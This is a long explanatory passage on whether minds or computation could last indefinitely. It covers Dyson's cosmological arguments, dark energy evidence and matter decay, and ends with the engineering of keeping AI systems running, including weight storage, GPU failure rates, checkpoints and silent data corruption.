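Their most general objection applies with or without acceleration. A system drops to a lower energy state each time it gives off heat. To do this infinitely often on finite energy, it needs infinitely many states, spaced more and more closely towards the bottom. A finite system doesn't have these, because there is a gap between its lowest state and the next.

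For an electron in a box one centimetre wide, the energy gap between the lowest state and the next is equivalent to a temperature of about 10⁻¹⁰ kelvin. At temperatures far below that, the electron almost never has enough energy to leave its lowest state. A computer made of such electrons would stop working, however much energy it had left.

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, reply that the argument works only if the cosmic horizon has a fixed size, as it does when dark energy is constant. If the horizon grows, longer wavelengths fit inside it and new lower-energy states become available. They call this reply speculative and question whether a system that can use those states is finite. The electron in the box could use those states only if its box also grew.

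### Analogue life

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted the argument about energy gaps for any system confined to a fixed volume, and for digital life, which processes information in discrete states. He argued that analogue life, which would use continuous quantities as a vinyl record does, could survive if its volume could grow.

He returned to the example of the Black Cloud. The electric and gravitational energies that hold the cloud together are inversely proportional to distance, so at half the temperature the cloud is twice as wide. The typical momentum of its grains falls as the square root of the temperature. The number of quantum states open to a grain depends on its range of positions times its range of momentum, in each of three dimensions. If L is the cloud's width, this product grows as L × L^(−1/2), or L^(1/2), in each dimension, so the number of states grows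 as L^(3/2). The cloud gains states as it cools, and the energy gaps between them shrink faster than the temperature.

A cloud held together by its own gravity contracts and heats up when it loses energy, so it would have to use some of its stored energy to expand. The amount needed is finite, because even pulling the grains infinitely far apart takes only finite energy.

The cloud also doesn't follow the scaling hypothesis exactly. At half the temperature, a grain takes about 2.8 times as long to cross the cloud, instead of twice as long. If thoughts slow down by that much and the hibernation schedule stays the same, subjective time is infinite and energy use is finite for any α above 2/7 and up to 2/5, which includes Dyson's 3/8.

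Dyson proposed an analogue memory in 1979, because he thought immortality hardly worthwhile for anyone who had to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new memories. The number of atoms available limits the capacity of a digital memory. But a society could store a number in the angle between two stars, and measure the angle to more digits as the stars moved apart. The capacity of such a memory grows as the logarithm of time.

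This growth is very slow. If the precision of the angle improves in proportion to time, each doubling of the universe's age adds one bit. In Dyson's example, the society's total experience grows tenfold while each angle gains about 13 bits. The society could permanently remember only a shrinking fraction of its experience, and Dyson acknowledged these "severe constraints" on acquiring permanent knowledge.

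The limits on digital memory also apply to analogue memory. Noise blurs any continuous quantity, so a stored angle has only as many usable values as someone can tell apart. Likewise, the information the black cloud can hold depends on how many distinguishable states it has. Dyson's proposal therefore requires that number to grow without bound.

Krauss makes a similar point in *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, published in Creative Nonfiction. A civilisation with finite energy could keep thinking only if its energy levels kept getting closer together, and Krauss and Starkman doubt that anything can do this forever. Dyson showed how his cloud's energy levels could get closer together, but not how the cloud could think or how it could avoid accidents forever.

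The reply fails in an accelerating universe with constant dark energy. Noyes and Lindesay explain in *Scientific Eschatology* that an endlessly growing memory needs unlimited entropy, because entropy measures how many states are available. The region inside a horizon of fixed size has a finite maximum entropy, which limits both analogue and digital memories. The distant stars in Dyson's example would also disappear from view.

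### Why a finite mind must repeat itself

A machine with three on-off switches has eight possible states. After eight steps it has made nine visits to those states, counting its starting state, so it must have visited at least one of them twice. If the machine is deterministic and receives nothing from outside, its present state determines its next one. Whatever followed the first visit therefore also follows the second, and the machine repeats the same loop forever.

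The same argument applies to any finite number of states. A mind that could store 10¹⁵ bits would have 2 to the power 10¹⁵ states, a number with about 300 trillion digits. The mind could go on for a very long time without repeating itself, but not forever.

If the machine is reversible, the loop must include its starting state, because two different states can't lead to the same next state. An irreversible machine may instead enter a loop that never returns to its starting state. Randomness or outside input can break the loop but can't create more states, so a finite mind that kept receiving new information forever would still have only a finite number of different thoughts.

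Krauss and Starkman call such an existence a prison and ask whether it would be living. But the mind would not experience it as a prison, because its memories the second time round would be exactly the same as the first, so it couldn't notice the repetition or get bored. The later rounds are worth as much as the first if each experience has value when it happens, but they add nothing if value comes from learning or finishing new things.

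Repetition counts as endless activity under the definition used here, because moments don't have to be different to be counted. A three-digit counter that runs forever, returning to 000 after 999, takes infinitely many steps but shows only a thousand different numbers. A mind with a finite number of states can't have the stronger kind of immortality Dyson wanted, in which knowledge and memory keep growing.

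Krauss and Starkman allow that a mind might shuffle the same data forever without dissipating energy. But Aharonov and colleagues showed that noise quickly corrupts a reversible machine that never discards entropy, so even a mind that only repeated the same thoughts would need either perfect protection from noise or endless repairs.

### The premises still in dispute

Dyson came to think that both sides were right under their own assumptions, since life must end if it is digital but may last forever if it is analogue. Krauss and Starkman disagreed, writing that "over the long haul life is digital". The dispute is about whether a fixed amount of matter can keep spreading out to gain new states and still work as a mind, rather than about how brains work. The calculation for the cloud suggests that it can gain the states, but whether it could still think is unknown. Dyson did not know what would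 replace nerves or a brain at very low temperatures.

The dispute over energy has also drawn attention away from accidents. To last forever, a society that follows Dyson's scheme needs its risk of a fatal accident per moment to keep falling, and neither side explains how it could.

The future of dark energy could determine whether endless activity on finite energy is possible, whatever minds are made of. After astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was accelerating, Overbye (2002), in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, reported Dyson's admission that "all bets are off". Dyson's scheme fails if dark energy is constant, because the temperature stops falling. But if dark energy weakens over time, the minimum temperature may fall too, and Freese and Kinney find that Dyson's calculation still holds in many such universes. They conclude that even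 then, a finite system could store only a finite number of memories while the expansion kept accelerating.

According to *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026), recent results from DESI, a survey of galaxies, seem to indicate that dark energy changes, and they leave open the possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. Dyson had worked out that a society in a collapsing universe could try to fit infinitely many thoughts into the time left by thinking faster as the universe heated up, but that this would take infinite energy. If the society stayed close to the temperature of its surroundings, it would have only a finite number of thoughts even with that much energy. It would have to run hotter to have infinitely many.

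## Cosmic expansion and the decay of matter

A society can think forever on a finite store of energy only if its surroundings keep getting colder. If dark energy has a constant density, the surroundings will eventually stop cooling, and each group of galaxies will be isolated with a fixed supply of matter, which may decay.

### How expansion isolates groups of galaxies

Under a constant dark energy, the expansion settles into a steady pattern in which distances between unbound galaxies grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 18 billion years. The outward acceleration increases with distance, while the pull of gravity weakens with it. Around any mass M, the two balance at a distance

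r = (GM/H²)^(1/3),

where G is the gravitational constant and H is the final expansion rate, one divided by 18 billion years. Matter further out than this cannot stay bound.

The Local Group consists of the Milky Way, the Andromeda galaxy and their small companions. If its mass is three trillion Suns, it can hold matter within about five million light years. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so it will stay bound to the Milky Way. The Virgo Cluster, the nearest large cluster, has a mass of up to about 10¹⁵ Suns, enough to hold matter within about 37 million light years. The Local Group is about 54 million light years from it, so cosmic expansion will carry the two apart. Simulations that Kentaro Nagamine and Abraham Loeb published in 2003 showed the Local Group ending up alone, although Krauss and Starkman had treated the whole local supercluster as bound.

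Space about 18 billion light years away recedes at the speed of light. This distance is the *de Sitter horizon*, and nothing beyond it can ever reach an observer. As a galaxy approaches the horizon, its light arrives fainter and at longer wavelengths. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched the light of every galaxy outside the supercluster by a factor of more than 5,000. In a little over two trillion years, the factor will exceed 10⁵³, and even the most energetic gamma rays will have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide. The smallest stars will still be shining then, but astronomers will be able to detect only their own galaxy.

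A civilisation that acted early could send machines to bring back matter from other galaxy groups. Once those groups are out of reach, it has to live on what it has collected.

### The minimum temperature

In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking calculated that a de Sitter horizon surrounds every observer with faint thermal radiation. Its temperature is

T = ħc/(2πkR),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c the speed of light, k Boltzmann's constant and R the distance to the horizon. With Krauss and Starkman's value of 1.7 × 10²⁶ metres for R, the temperature is about 2.1 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. This is a prediction, and the radiation is far too faint to measure. The microwave background left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin, should cool to the same temperature in about 1.2 trillion years. After that, the surroundings stop getting colder, and Dyson's hibernation scheme fails.

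A society could not live on this radiation, even though it never fades, because an engine needs somewhere colder to put its waste heat, and nothing in such a universe is naturally colder than the background. A society could build a refrigerator to make a cold spot, but Krauss and Starkman point out that the cooling takes more free energy than an engine could then extract. Unlike the energy in an ordinary store of heat, the radiation's energy also belongs to empty space itself, so nobody could draw on it without changing the dark energy.

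### The erasure budget

Landauer's bound turns the minimum temperature into a limit on thought. If a civilisation converted a mass M entirely into energy and spent all of it on erasing bits at temperature T, the number of erasures would be

N = Mc²/(kT ln 2).

For the Local Group, the inputs are:

- a mass of three trillion Suns, or 6 × 10⁴² kilograms, equivalent to 5.4 × 10⁵⁹ joules
- a temperature of 2.1 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, at which erasing one bit takes about 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules.

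The result is about 2.6 × 10¹¹² erasures. Estimates of the Local Group's mass differ by a factor of about two, which hardly matters here. About five sixths of the mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use as fuel. Ordinary matter alone would allow about 4 × 10¹¹¹ erasures. The much larger figure of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits that Krauss and Starkman gave elsewhere assumes that a civilisation gathers energy from far beyond its own group.

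At Dyson's estimate of 10³³ bits per moment for present humanity, 2.6 × 10¹¹² erasures would support as much experience as humanity would have in about 8 × 10⁷¹ years at its present rate. Most of these erasures are possible only if the civilisation waits for its surroundings to cool. A civilisation that used the same energy today, with its surroundings at 2.7 kelvin, would get only about 2 × 10⁸² erasures.

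No real civilisation could reach the full number. Radiation at the minimum temperature has a typical wavelength about eight times the distance to the horizon, so no radiator could emit it efficiently, and a working machine would have to run warmer. Turning all matter into energy is also very difficult. Fusing hydrogen into heavier elements, for example, converts less than 1% of its mass into energy.

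Reversible computing could make this budget last longer, but noise would still make some erasures necessary. With the same noise rate as before, the million-bit memory from the earlier example of Tanabe's formula would need at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ watts at the minimum temperature. At that power, the mass-energy of the Local Group could maintain the memory for about 10⁹⁸ years.

### Finite entropy and recurrences

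The horizon also has an entropy, which is proportional to its area:

S = πkR²/l²,

where l is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. For our universe this comes to about 3.5 × 10¹²² in units of k, or 5 × 10¹²² bits. Most physicists take this as the maximum entropy of everything inside the horizon, so no memory there could ever hold more. When a civilisation's waste heat crosses the horizon, the horizon's entropy rises by the heat divided by the temperature. Sending out all the mass-energy of the Local Group would add 2.6 × 10¹¹² bits, which is the erasure budget again.

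A finite entropy suggests a finite number of states. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated mechanical system confined to a limited range of states eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. If the region inside the horizon behaves the same way, everything in it will happen again after roughly 10 to the power 10¹²² years, a number so large that converting it to seconds would not visibly change it.

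Such a recurrence would not count as survival, because no record passes from one occurrence to the next. Only thin radiation in equilibrium exists between them. If a library burned down and, long afterwards, randomly moving molecules formed a book with the same words as a lost one, the new book would not have been copied from the old one, and any other text of the same length would have been just as likely to form. Similarly, a person who arose this way would have memories of events that did not cause those memories.

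Most of these reappearances would also be brief. The chance that a fluctuation produces an object of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a one-kilogram object this is about e^(−3 × 10⁶⁹), whereas the wait for a full recurrence is about e^(3.5 × 10¹²²). Lone brains in empty space, which physicists call Boltzmann brains, would therefore appear far more often than whole civilisations, and would die at once. Many physicists distrust any theory that predicts them. Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack argued in 2014 that an undisturbed de Sitter universe settles into a state in which no such fluctuations happen.

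### Which kinds of dark energy would leave Dyson's strategy open

All these limits assume that dark energy stays constant. Freese and Kinney asked what happens if it weakens. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density never changes. Any value below −1/3 makes the expansion accelerate, and any value above −1 makes the density fall as space expands. For a constant w, the expansion rate changes as

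dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H².

If w = −1, the right-hand side is zero, so H is constant, and so is the horizon's temperature, which is proportional to H. If w is even slightly above −1, both fall as 1/t. Dyson's society has to cool as t^(−p), with p above 1/3 and at most 1/2, while staying warmer than its surroundings. It can do so because the surroundings cool faster, as 1/t. The strategy therefore works for every constant w above −1, even if the expansion accelerates forever.

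They then let w vary. In models called quintessence, dark energy is a field that fills space and changes slowly, like a ball rolling down a gentle slope. If φ is the value of the field and its potential energy is proportional to φⁿ, with n negative, the horizon's temperature falls as t^(−q), where

q = |n|/(4 + |n|).

Dyson's society needs q above 1/3, and so n below −2. With n = −1, the background cools as t^(−1/5), and the society would have to cool so slowly that it would run out of energy. With n = −4, the background cools as t^(−1/2), which is fast enough. Dyson's example, with p = 3/8, requires n below −2.4.

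Freese and Kinney also consider "Cardassian" expansion, a proposal in which an altered law of gravity, rather than dark energy, makes the expansion speed up. The simplest version behaves like dark energy with a constant w above −1, so the strategy remains possible. Quantum computing does not change any of these results, because even on very optimistic assumptions it reduces the energy per thought by a fixed factor, which cannot make an infinite total finite.

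These results concern energy and temperature only, so they don't answer the objections about broken alarm clocks, accidents and finite memory.

### Is dark energy changing?

The best evidence that dark energy may be weakening comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be one particular distance apart. DESI measures how large that distance looks at different times in the universe's history, which shows how fast it was expanding. Berkeley Lab (2026), which manages the project, reports that DESI completed its planned map in April 2026, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. Published results use only the first three years of data.

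Astronomers usually fit these data with a w that changes in a straight line as the universe grows. They combine DESI's measurements with the microwave background and with supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance. In 2025 the combined data differed from what constant dark energy predicts by 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 standard deviations (σ), depending on which supernova collection they used. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a difference of at least 4.2σ about once in 37,000 trials. The usual standard for a discovery in physics is 5σ, or about once in 1.7 million.

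Later work has weakened the case for changing dark energy. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reanalysis of the supernovae behind the 4.2σ result reduced it to about 3.2σ. Merging two of the main collections into one consistent set of 2,884 supernovae gives 3.3σ by one method and 3.1σ by another. Chance would produce a 3.3σ result about once in a thousand trials. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises the model with changing dark energy for being more flexible, only weakly favours it.

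No single kind of measurement clearly shows dark energy changing. Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, find that DESI's data alone are consistent with a cosmological constant. The disagreement with a constant is 2.8σ when microwave background data are added, 1.6σ when supernovae are added instead, and 3.1σ when both are added. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), which measures distances using galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them, finds a disagreement that reaches 2.3σ only when its data are combined with both DESI and supernovae. According to *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of the microwave background measured from the South Pole, two of the three supernova collections now give a disagreement below 3σ.

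Several slightly inconsistent measurements may together reveal a change in dark energy that none of them could show alone, but an undetected error in one of them could have the same effect. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) describes a test of this using DESI's first-year data. Leaving out the 194 nearest supernovae removed nearly all the advantage of changing dark energy over constant dark energy. The three-year data favour a change even without supernovae, so errors in the measurements of nearby supernovae can't be the whole explanation.

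Cosmologists remain divided over whether dark energy is weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced", while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. Efstathiou says the team puts the chance of a fluke at one in 50,000, but that figure matches the strongest result from 2025, and later results have been weaker. As of late 2026, the evidence is suggestive but well short of a discovery. Berkeley Lab expects the first dark energy results from all five years of DESI data in 2027.

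### Models that end in collapse

A change in dark energy today is not enough to predict where the change will end. The straight-line fit only summarises the past, so it is no guide to the future. Extending the line with Camilleri and colleagues' values would make dark energy behave like ordinary matter by the time the universe was 2.4 times its present size, but there is no physical reason to expect this. The fit is a poor guide even to the present. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) finds that, with this fit, DESI and microwave data together are not enough to determine whether the expansion is still accelerating.

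Predicting the universe's future requires a model of dark energy. Gialamas considers a field that starts near the top of a hill in its potential energy and rolls into a valley. If the energy at the bottom is positive, dark energy settles at a new constant value and the minimum temperature returns. If it is exactly zero, the horizon can grow forever. If it is negative, the expansion eventually stops and the universe collapses.

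Fitting this model to the data gives a 93.8% probability that the bottom is negative. That figure assumes the model is right and depends on the ranges allowed for its parameters, so it isn't the probability that the universe will collapse. Before any data are included, those ranges already give a probability of roughly 44% that the bottom is negative. The single best fit lies in the other 6.2%, where the universe does not collapse. In that case the minimum temperature would be about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so Dyson's strategy would still fail. The best fit also requires the field to start extraordinarily close to the top of the hill, and Gialamas does not explain why it would.

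Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, calculate when the universe could collapse, using a model that combines a very light hypothetical particle, called an axion, with a negative constant energy of empty space. With the best-fitting values, the expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when the universe is 1.69 times its present size, and the universe collapses about 20 billion years from now. With average values, the collapse comes about seven billion years later. The data are also consistent with a constant of zero, in which case the universe never collapses. Luu and colleagues based their argument for changing dark energy on the 4.2σ result, which has since weakened.

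Collapse on this schedule would make the other limits irrelevant. The microwave background would never get colder than about 1.6 kelvin, so the energy of the Local Group would be enough for about 3 × 10⁸² bit erasures, 10³⁰ times fewer than in a universe that expands forever. Many small stars would still be burning at the end.

### How long matter lasts

If the universe keeps expanding, the next question is how long its matter can last. The times below are rough, and the longest ones come from extrapolating known physics far beyond what experiments have tested.

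| Process | Time from now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stars stop forming and burn out | about 10¹⁴ years | decline observed, end predicted |
| Protons decay | over 10³⁴ years, if ever | speculative |
| Solids flow like liquids by tunnelling | about 10⁶⁵ years | predicted |
| Black holes evaporate | 10⁶⁷ to 10¹⁰⁰ years | predicted |
| White dwarfs evaporate | about 10⁷⁸ years | speculative and disputed |
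| Matter turns to iron by tunnelling | about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years | predicted, if protons are stable |
| Empty space decays | at any time, or never | speculative |

Galaxies now form stars at roughly a tenth of the rate they did ten billion years ago because they are using up their gas. The smallest stars burn for around ten trillion years. In 1997 Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin estimated that ordinary star formation would end within about 10¹⁴ years. The galaxy would then consist mostly of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are the cores of dead stars, along with black holes and brown dwarfs, which are too small to have become stars. A civilisation could still fuse the hydrogen in brown dwarfs, or drop matter into spinning black holes, which can release up to about 42% of the matter's mass as energy. It would have to do so before the galaxy dispersed, because close encounters between stars would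 eject most of them over about 10²⁰ years, and cosmic expansion would then carry them out of reach.

Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons decay into lighter particles. Physicists have looked for this in Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water under a mountain in Japan, where a decay would produce a flash of light. In 2020 they reported finding no decays of the most commonly predicted kind, into a positron and a neutral pion, in 450,000 tonne-years of data. If protons do decay in this way, the average lifetime for this kind of decay must exceed 2.4 × 10³⁴ years.

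If protons and the neutrons in atoms have a mean lifetime of 10³⁵ years, a human body would lose one of them about every two million years. A machine could replace its missing atoms for a long time, but its spare parts would decay at the same rate, so they could not protect it indefinitely. The ordinary matter of the Local Group contains about 6 × 10⁶⁸ protons and neutrons, and only one would be left after about 160 lifetimes. Large black holes would release most of their energy long after that, when no machine made of atoms would be left to use it for erasing information.

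Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes give off thermal radiation and so slowly lose mass. Nobody has observed this radiation, but most physicists accept that it exists. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin. It currently absorbs more from the microwave background than it emits, and will start to shrink only when the background is colder than it is. It would then take about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years to disappear. This time grows as the cube of the mass, so the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would last about 10⁸⁷ years and the largest known ones about 10¹⁰⁰. Because a black hole turns its whole mass into radiation, it could in principle supply the complete conversion of mass to energy that the erasure budget assumes, although one with the mass of the Sun emits only about 10⁻²⁸ watts.

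**Stellar remnants.** In 2025 Heino Falcke, Michael Wondrak and Walter van Suijlekom argued that objects without a horizon evaporate as black holes do, because any strong curvature of space creates pairs of particles. They calculated that white dwarfs would last about 10⁷⁸ years and neutron stars about 10⁶⁸. Wondrak and colleagues had introduced the method in 2023, and other physicists had already objected that its approximation fails in this situation and that an unchanging star produces no such radiation. A star also can't radiate away the mass of its protons and neutrons unless those particles can disappear, which requires something like proton decay. If the claim is right, it limits how long stellar remnants can last even if protons otherwise last forever, but it has little support so far.

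**Solid matter.** Even a solid at absolute zero can't store information permanently. Heat-driven errors would stop at that temperature, but atoms would still move by quantum tunnelling. Dyson estimated in 1979 that the average wait for an atom to tunnel through an energy barrier is a vibration time multiplied by e^S, where S depends on the atom's mass and on the barrier's height and width. For atoms in a solid, S is about 200. With a vibration time of around 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, this gives roughly 10⁶⁵ years. Over such times a rock flows into a sphere under its own gravity, and any pattern engraved in it disappears.

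Physicists have observed tunnelling in many small systems. It limits how long an object can last without repair, but an active system could put displaced atoms back. Tunnelling between atomic nuclei is much slower. Dyson calculated that it would turn all ordinary matter into iron in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years if protons are stable.

The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, quantum tunnelling could create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached without warning. Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz estimated in 2018 that this would take around 10¹³⁹ years, and put the time above 10⁵⁸ years with 95% confidence. Other calculations give much longer times, and space could be completely stable if the top quark's mass differs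 slightly from the measured value or if an undiscovered particle stabilises it.

Within a horizon of fixed size, decay at a constant rate would threaten every part of a system at once, and the risk would never decline, so a system confined there would have no chance of lasting forever.

### Leaving the universe

Some physicists have asked whether a civilisation could escape these limits by leaving our universe. Krauss and Starkman mention creating "baby universes", new regions of space that branch off from ours. Freese and Kinney mention moving into a universe made in a laboratory, an idea that Alan Guth and Edward Farhi explored in the 1980s, or using wormholes, tunnels through space, to fetch energy or reach a better region. No known law clearly forbids making a new universe, and starting one might take only modest energy, because its growth would draw on the energy of its own gravity.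 If each inhabited universe produced more than one successor on average, the line of descent might never end. But in Guth and Farhi's work, the new universe either needs an initial singularity, a point of infinite density that nobody knows how to make, or has to form by an extremely unlikely tunnelling event. From outside it would look like a black hole, and the connection would close before anyone could travel through it or learn whether it had worked. A wormhole that stayed open would need negative energy in amounts that nobody has produced. Krauss and Starkman call such possibilities "vastly more speculative" than the rest of their analysis.

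## Keeping an AI system running

Most of the limits from cosmology lie billions of years away, but an AI system faces other limits much sooner because disks corrupt data, chips fail and agents make mistakes. For the system to keep running, its stored information has to survive, meaning its weights (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns) and any memory it has built up since training. It also needs working hardware, and its ongoing activity, such as a task that takes weeks, has to continue without a fatal error.

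An AI system's hardware, weights and work can each fail while the others survive. When a machine breaks, its operators can load the same weights onto another machine and restart, so the work is interrupted but the weights are safe. If someone deletes every copy of the weights, working hardware can't restore them. An agent with intact weights and working hardware can still ruin a month's work with one mistake.

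### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

An AI system can be restarted on a new machine because digital computers of the same type carry out the same instructions in the same way. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described the knowledge in such computers as immortal because it "does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

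Hinton contrasted this with *mortal computation*, in which a device learns to use the quirks of its own circuits. Two analogue chips from the same production line might respond slightly differently to the same voltage, so weights learned on one would give wrong answers on the other. Hinton considered such devices because they could be cheaper to make and use far less energy. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that human-level AI may need them, and accepts that their knowledge and skills would be lost when the hardware failed.

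A mortal device could still train another device to imitate its answers, but the imitation would only be approximate. Unlike von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, a mortal device has no tape that could be copied exactly.

Kleiner defines an immortal computation as one built from a standard set of operations, such as a processor's instruction set. Knowledge that is "immortal" in this sense can still be lost. A file of weights is useful only as long as it remains readable and someone has a machine that can carry out those operations, or a program that imitates such a machine.

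### Keeping the weights

Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, asks what it would take to have an even chance of keeping a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) for a century without error. If bits flip independently at a constant rate, each bit needs a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. Nobody could confirm that a storage system was this reliable, because even a thousand such systems, watched for a year, would have only a handful of flipped bits.

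Advertised lifetimes are a poor guide to how soon a given unit will lose data. One manufacturer claimed that its product would last an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. Rosenthal points out that the average would be the same if three units in ten lost data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million.

Measured error rates are far higher than the petabyte target allows. *Keeping Bits Safe* describes a test at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in which a program wrote large files to many storage systems and checked them over six months. About 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently wrong, and the systems had not reported these errors. A study of 1.5 million disk drives found more than 400,000 silent errors in 41 months. The studies are from 2007 and 2008, so present rates may differ.

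A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes. At the CERN rate, about 2,400 of its bytes would become corrupted every six months. Many of these errors would make little difference, but a flipped bit in the wrong place can make a weight enormous.

Checksums make such errors easy to repair. A checksum is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Damaged data almost always gives a different number, so when two copies differ, the owner of the model can use the checksum to tell which is wrong. Suppose the owner keeps three copies, divides each into a million blocks with their own checksums, and replaces any damaged block from a good copy. If the owner checks every six months and each bad byte falls in a different block, all three copies of some block will go bad about once in 36 years. With weekly checks, this happens about once in 24,000 years.

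The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but identical storage systems can share a software bug. Rosenthal also cites a report that operator error caused three quarters of the data losses at one supercomputer centre over 20 years. Moving the data to new hardware every few years doesn't reduce the risk by itself, since the data are exposed for just as long and each move can introduce errors. Even so, weights are the easiest part of an AI system to preserve, because two terabytes is little data and its owner can afford many copies in different places, on different kinds of storage.

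### How often the hardware fails

The best data on hardware come from training large models. Training divides the work among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. They usually have to work in step, so one failure stops them all.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, which is about once every three hours but only once per six years of GPU time. Lablup's own cluster of 504 GPUs had 17 failures in 55 days, or one per four and a half years of GPU time.

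Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78% of them, most often the GPUs' memory. With 100,000 GPUs, they put the time between failures at 18 minutes. If each server holds eight GPUs, the smaller job's rate would imply about 50 minutes, so machines seem to fail more often in the larger cluster.

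New types of hardware often have high failure rates at first. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate on a new AMD chip at Meta has more than halved from its peak, as engineers fixed faults that appeared only at large scale.

### Checkpoints and spare machines

To recover from these failures, operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue training. After a failure, they replace the broken machine and resume from the last checkpoint. They lose the time it takes to restart and the work done since that checkpoint.

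At 100,000 GPUs, restarts and repeated work can take up most of the time. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training, and some of that training repeats lost work. *PHOENIX* (2026) calculates that with a checkpoint every 100 steps and 20 seconds per step, a failure destroys an average of 16.7 minutes of work. If failures occur at random every 18 minutes on average, the cluster would reach the next checkpoint without a failure only about one time in six.

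Meta divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops training. The repaired group then copies the current weights from the healthy ones. On 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the delay per failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a similar scheme, assuming each chip is interrupted once a year on average, and finds that most of the cluster stays productive.

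Google keeps spare blocks of chips. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), its Ironwood supercomputer has 2,304 host computers. If each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would be working at once only about 10% of the time. Optical switches therefore connect blocks of 64 chips so that any working block can replace a broken one. The machine can run four jobs of 32 blocks each with 16 blocks to spare.

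Smaller clusters can use simpler methods. Lablup kept three spare servers for the 60 in use and restarted failed jobs automatically. Four of 12 series of automatic restarts succeeded, compared with one in eight manual recoveries, and the median downtime fell from 3.3 hours to 1.9, though these samples are small. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, so replacing a few bad machines can help a lot.

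Operators can also replace machines before they fail. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system, tested on data from the Chinese company ByteDance, that predicts four types of GPU fault with a median warning of 17 to 36 hours.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 21.9-day training run on 6,144 GPUs. The cluster spent 77.0% of that time on work that counted towards the final model. In the last 3.4 days, after engineers had fixed several problems, the share was 92.3%. With checkpoints and spares, a training run can continue even after many of its machines fail.

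### Silent data corruption

Checkpoints are less useful if nobody notices the failure. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines *silent data corruption* as a hardware fault producing a wrong result without any error signal. For example, a worn chip might occasionally multiply two numbers incorrectly. Checksums can't catch this, because the saved file accurately records the wrong answer. Every later checkpoint may also contain the damage.

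*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that silent corruption interrupted the training of Llama 3 six times in 54 days, and that Google expected it every week or two while training its Gemini models. In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

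Large errors aren't always the most harmful. *TrainSDC* explains that some fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step whenever one appears. This worked well in small models with up to 1.3 billion weights. But a chip with a permanent defect might repeat the mistake, so a different chip would have to do the recomputation.

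Google's Ironwood chips use idle moments to repeat a random sample of their calculations on different circuits. If the two answers differ, the chip is faulty and operators can remove it, even though they can't tell which answer is right. The method has found defective chips that every other test missed.

### Maintenance closure

All these repairs depend on people, both the technicians who fit new parts and the workers who run the power stations, chip factories and mines. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. If every failure permanently disabled a machine and nobody replaced it, half the machines would be lost within 14 months at 5% a month, or within three years at 2%.

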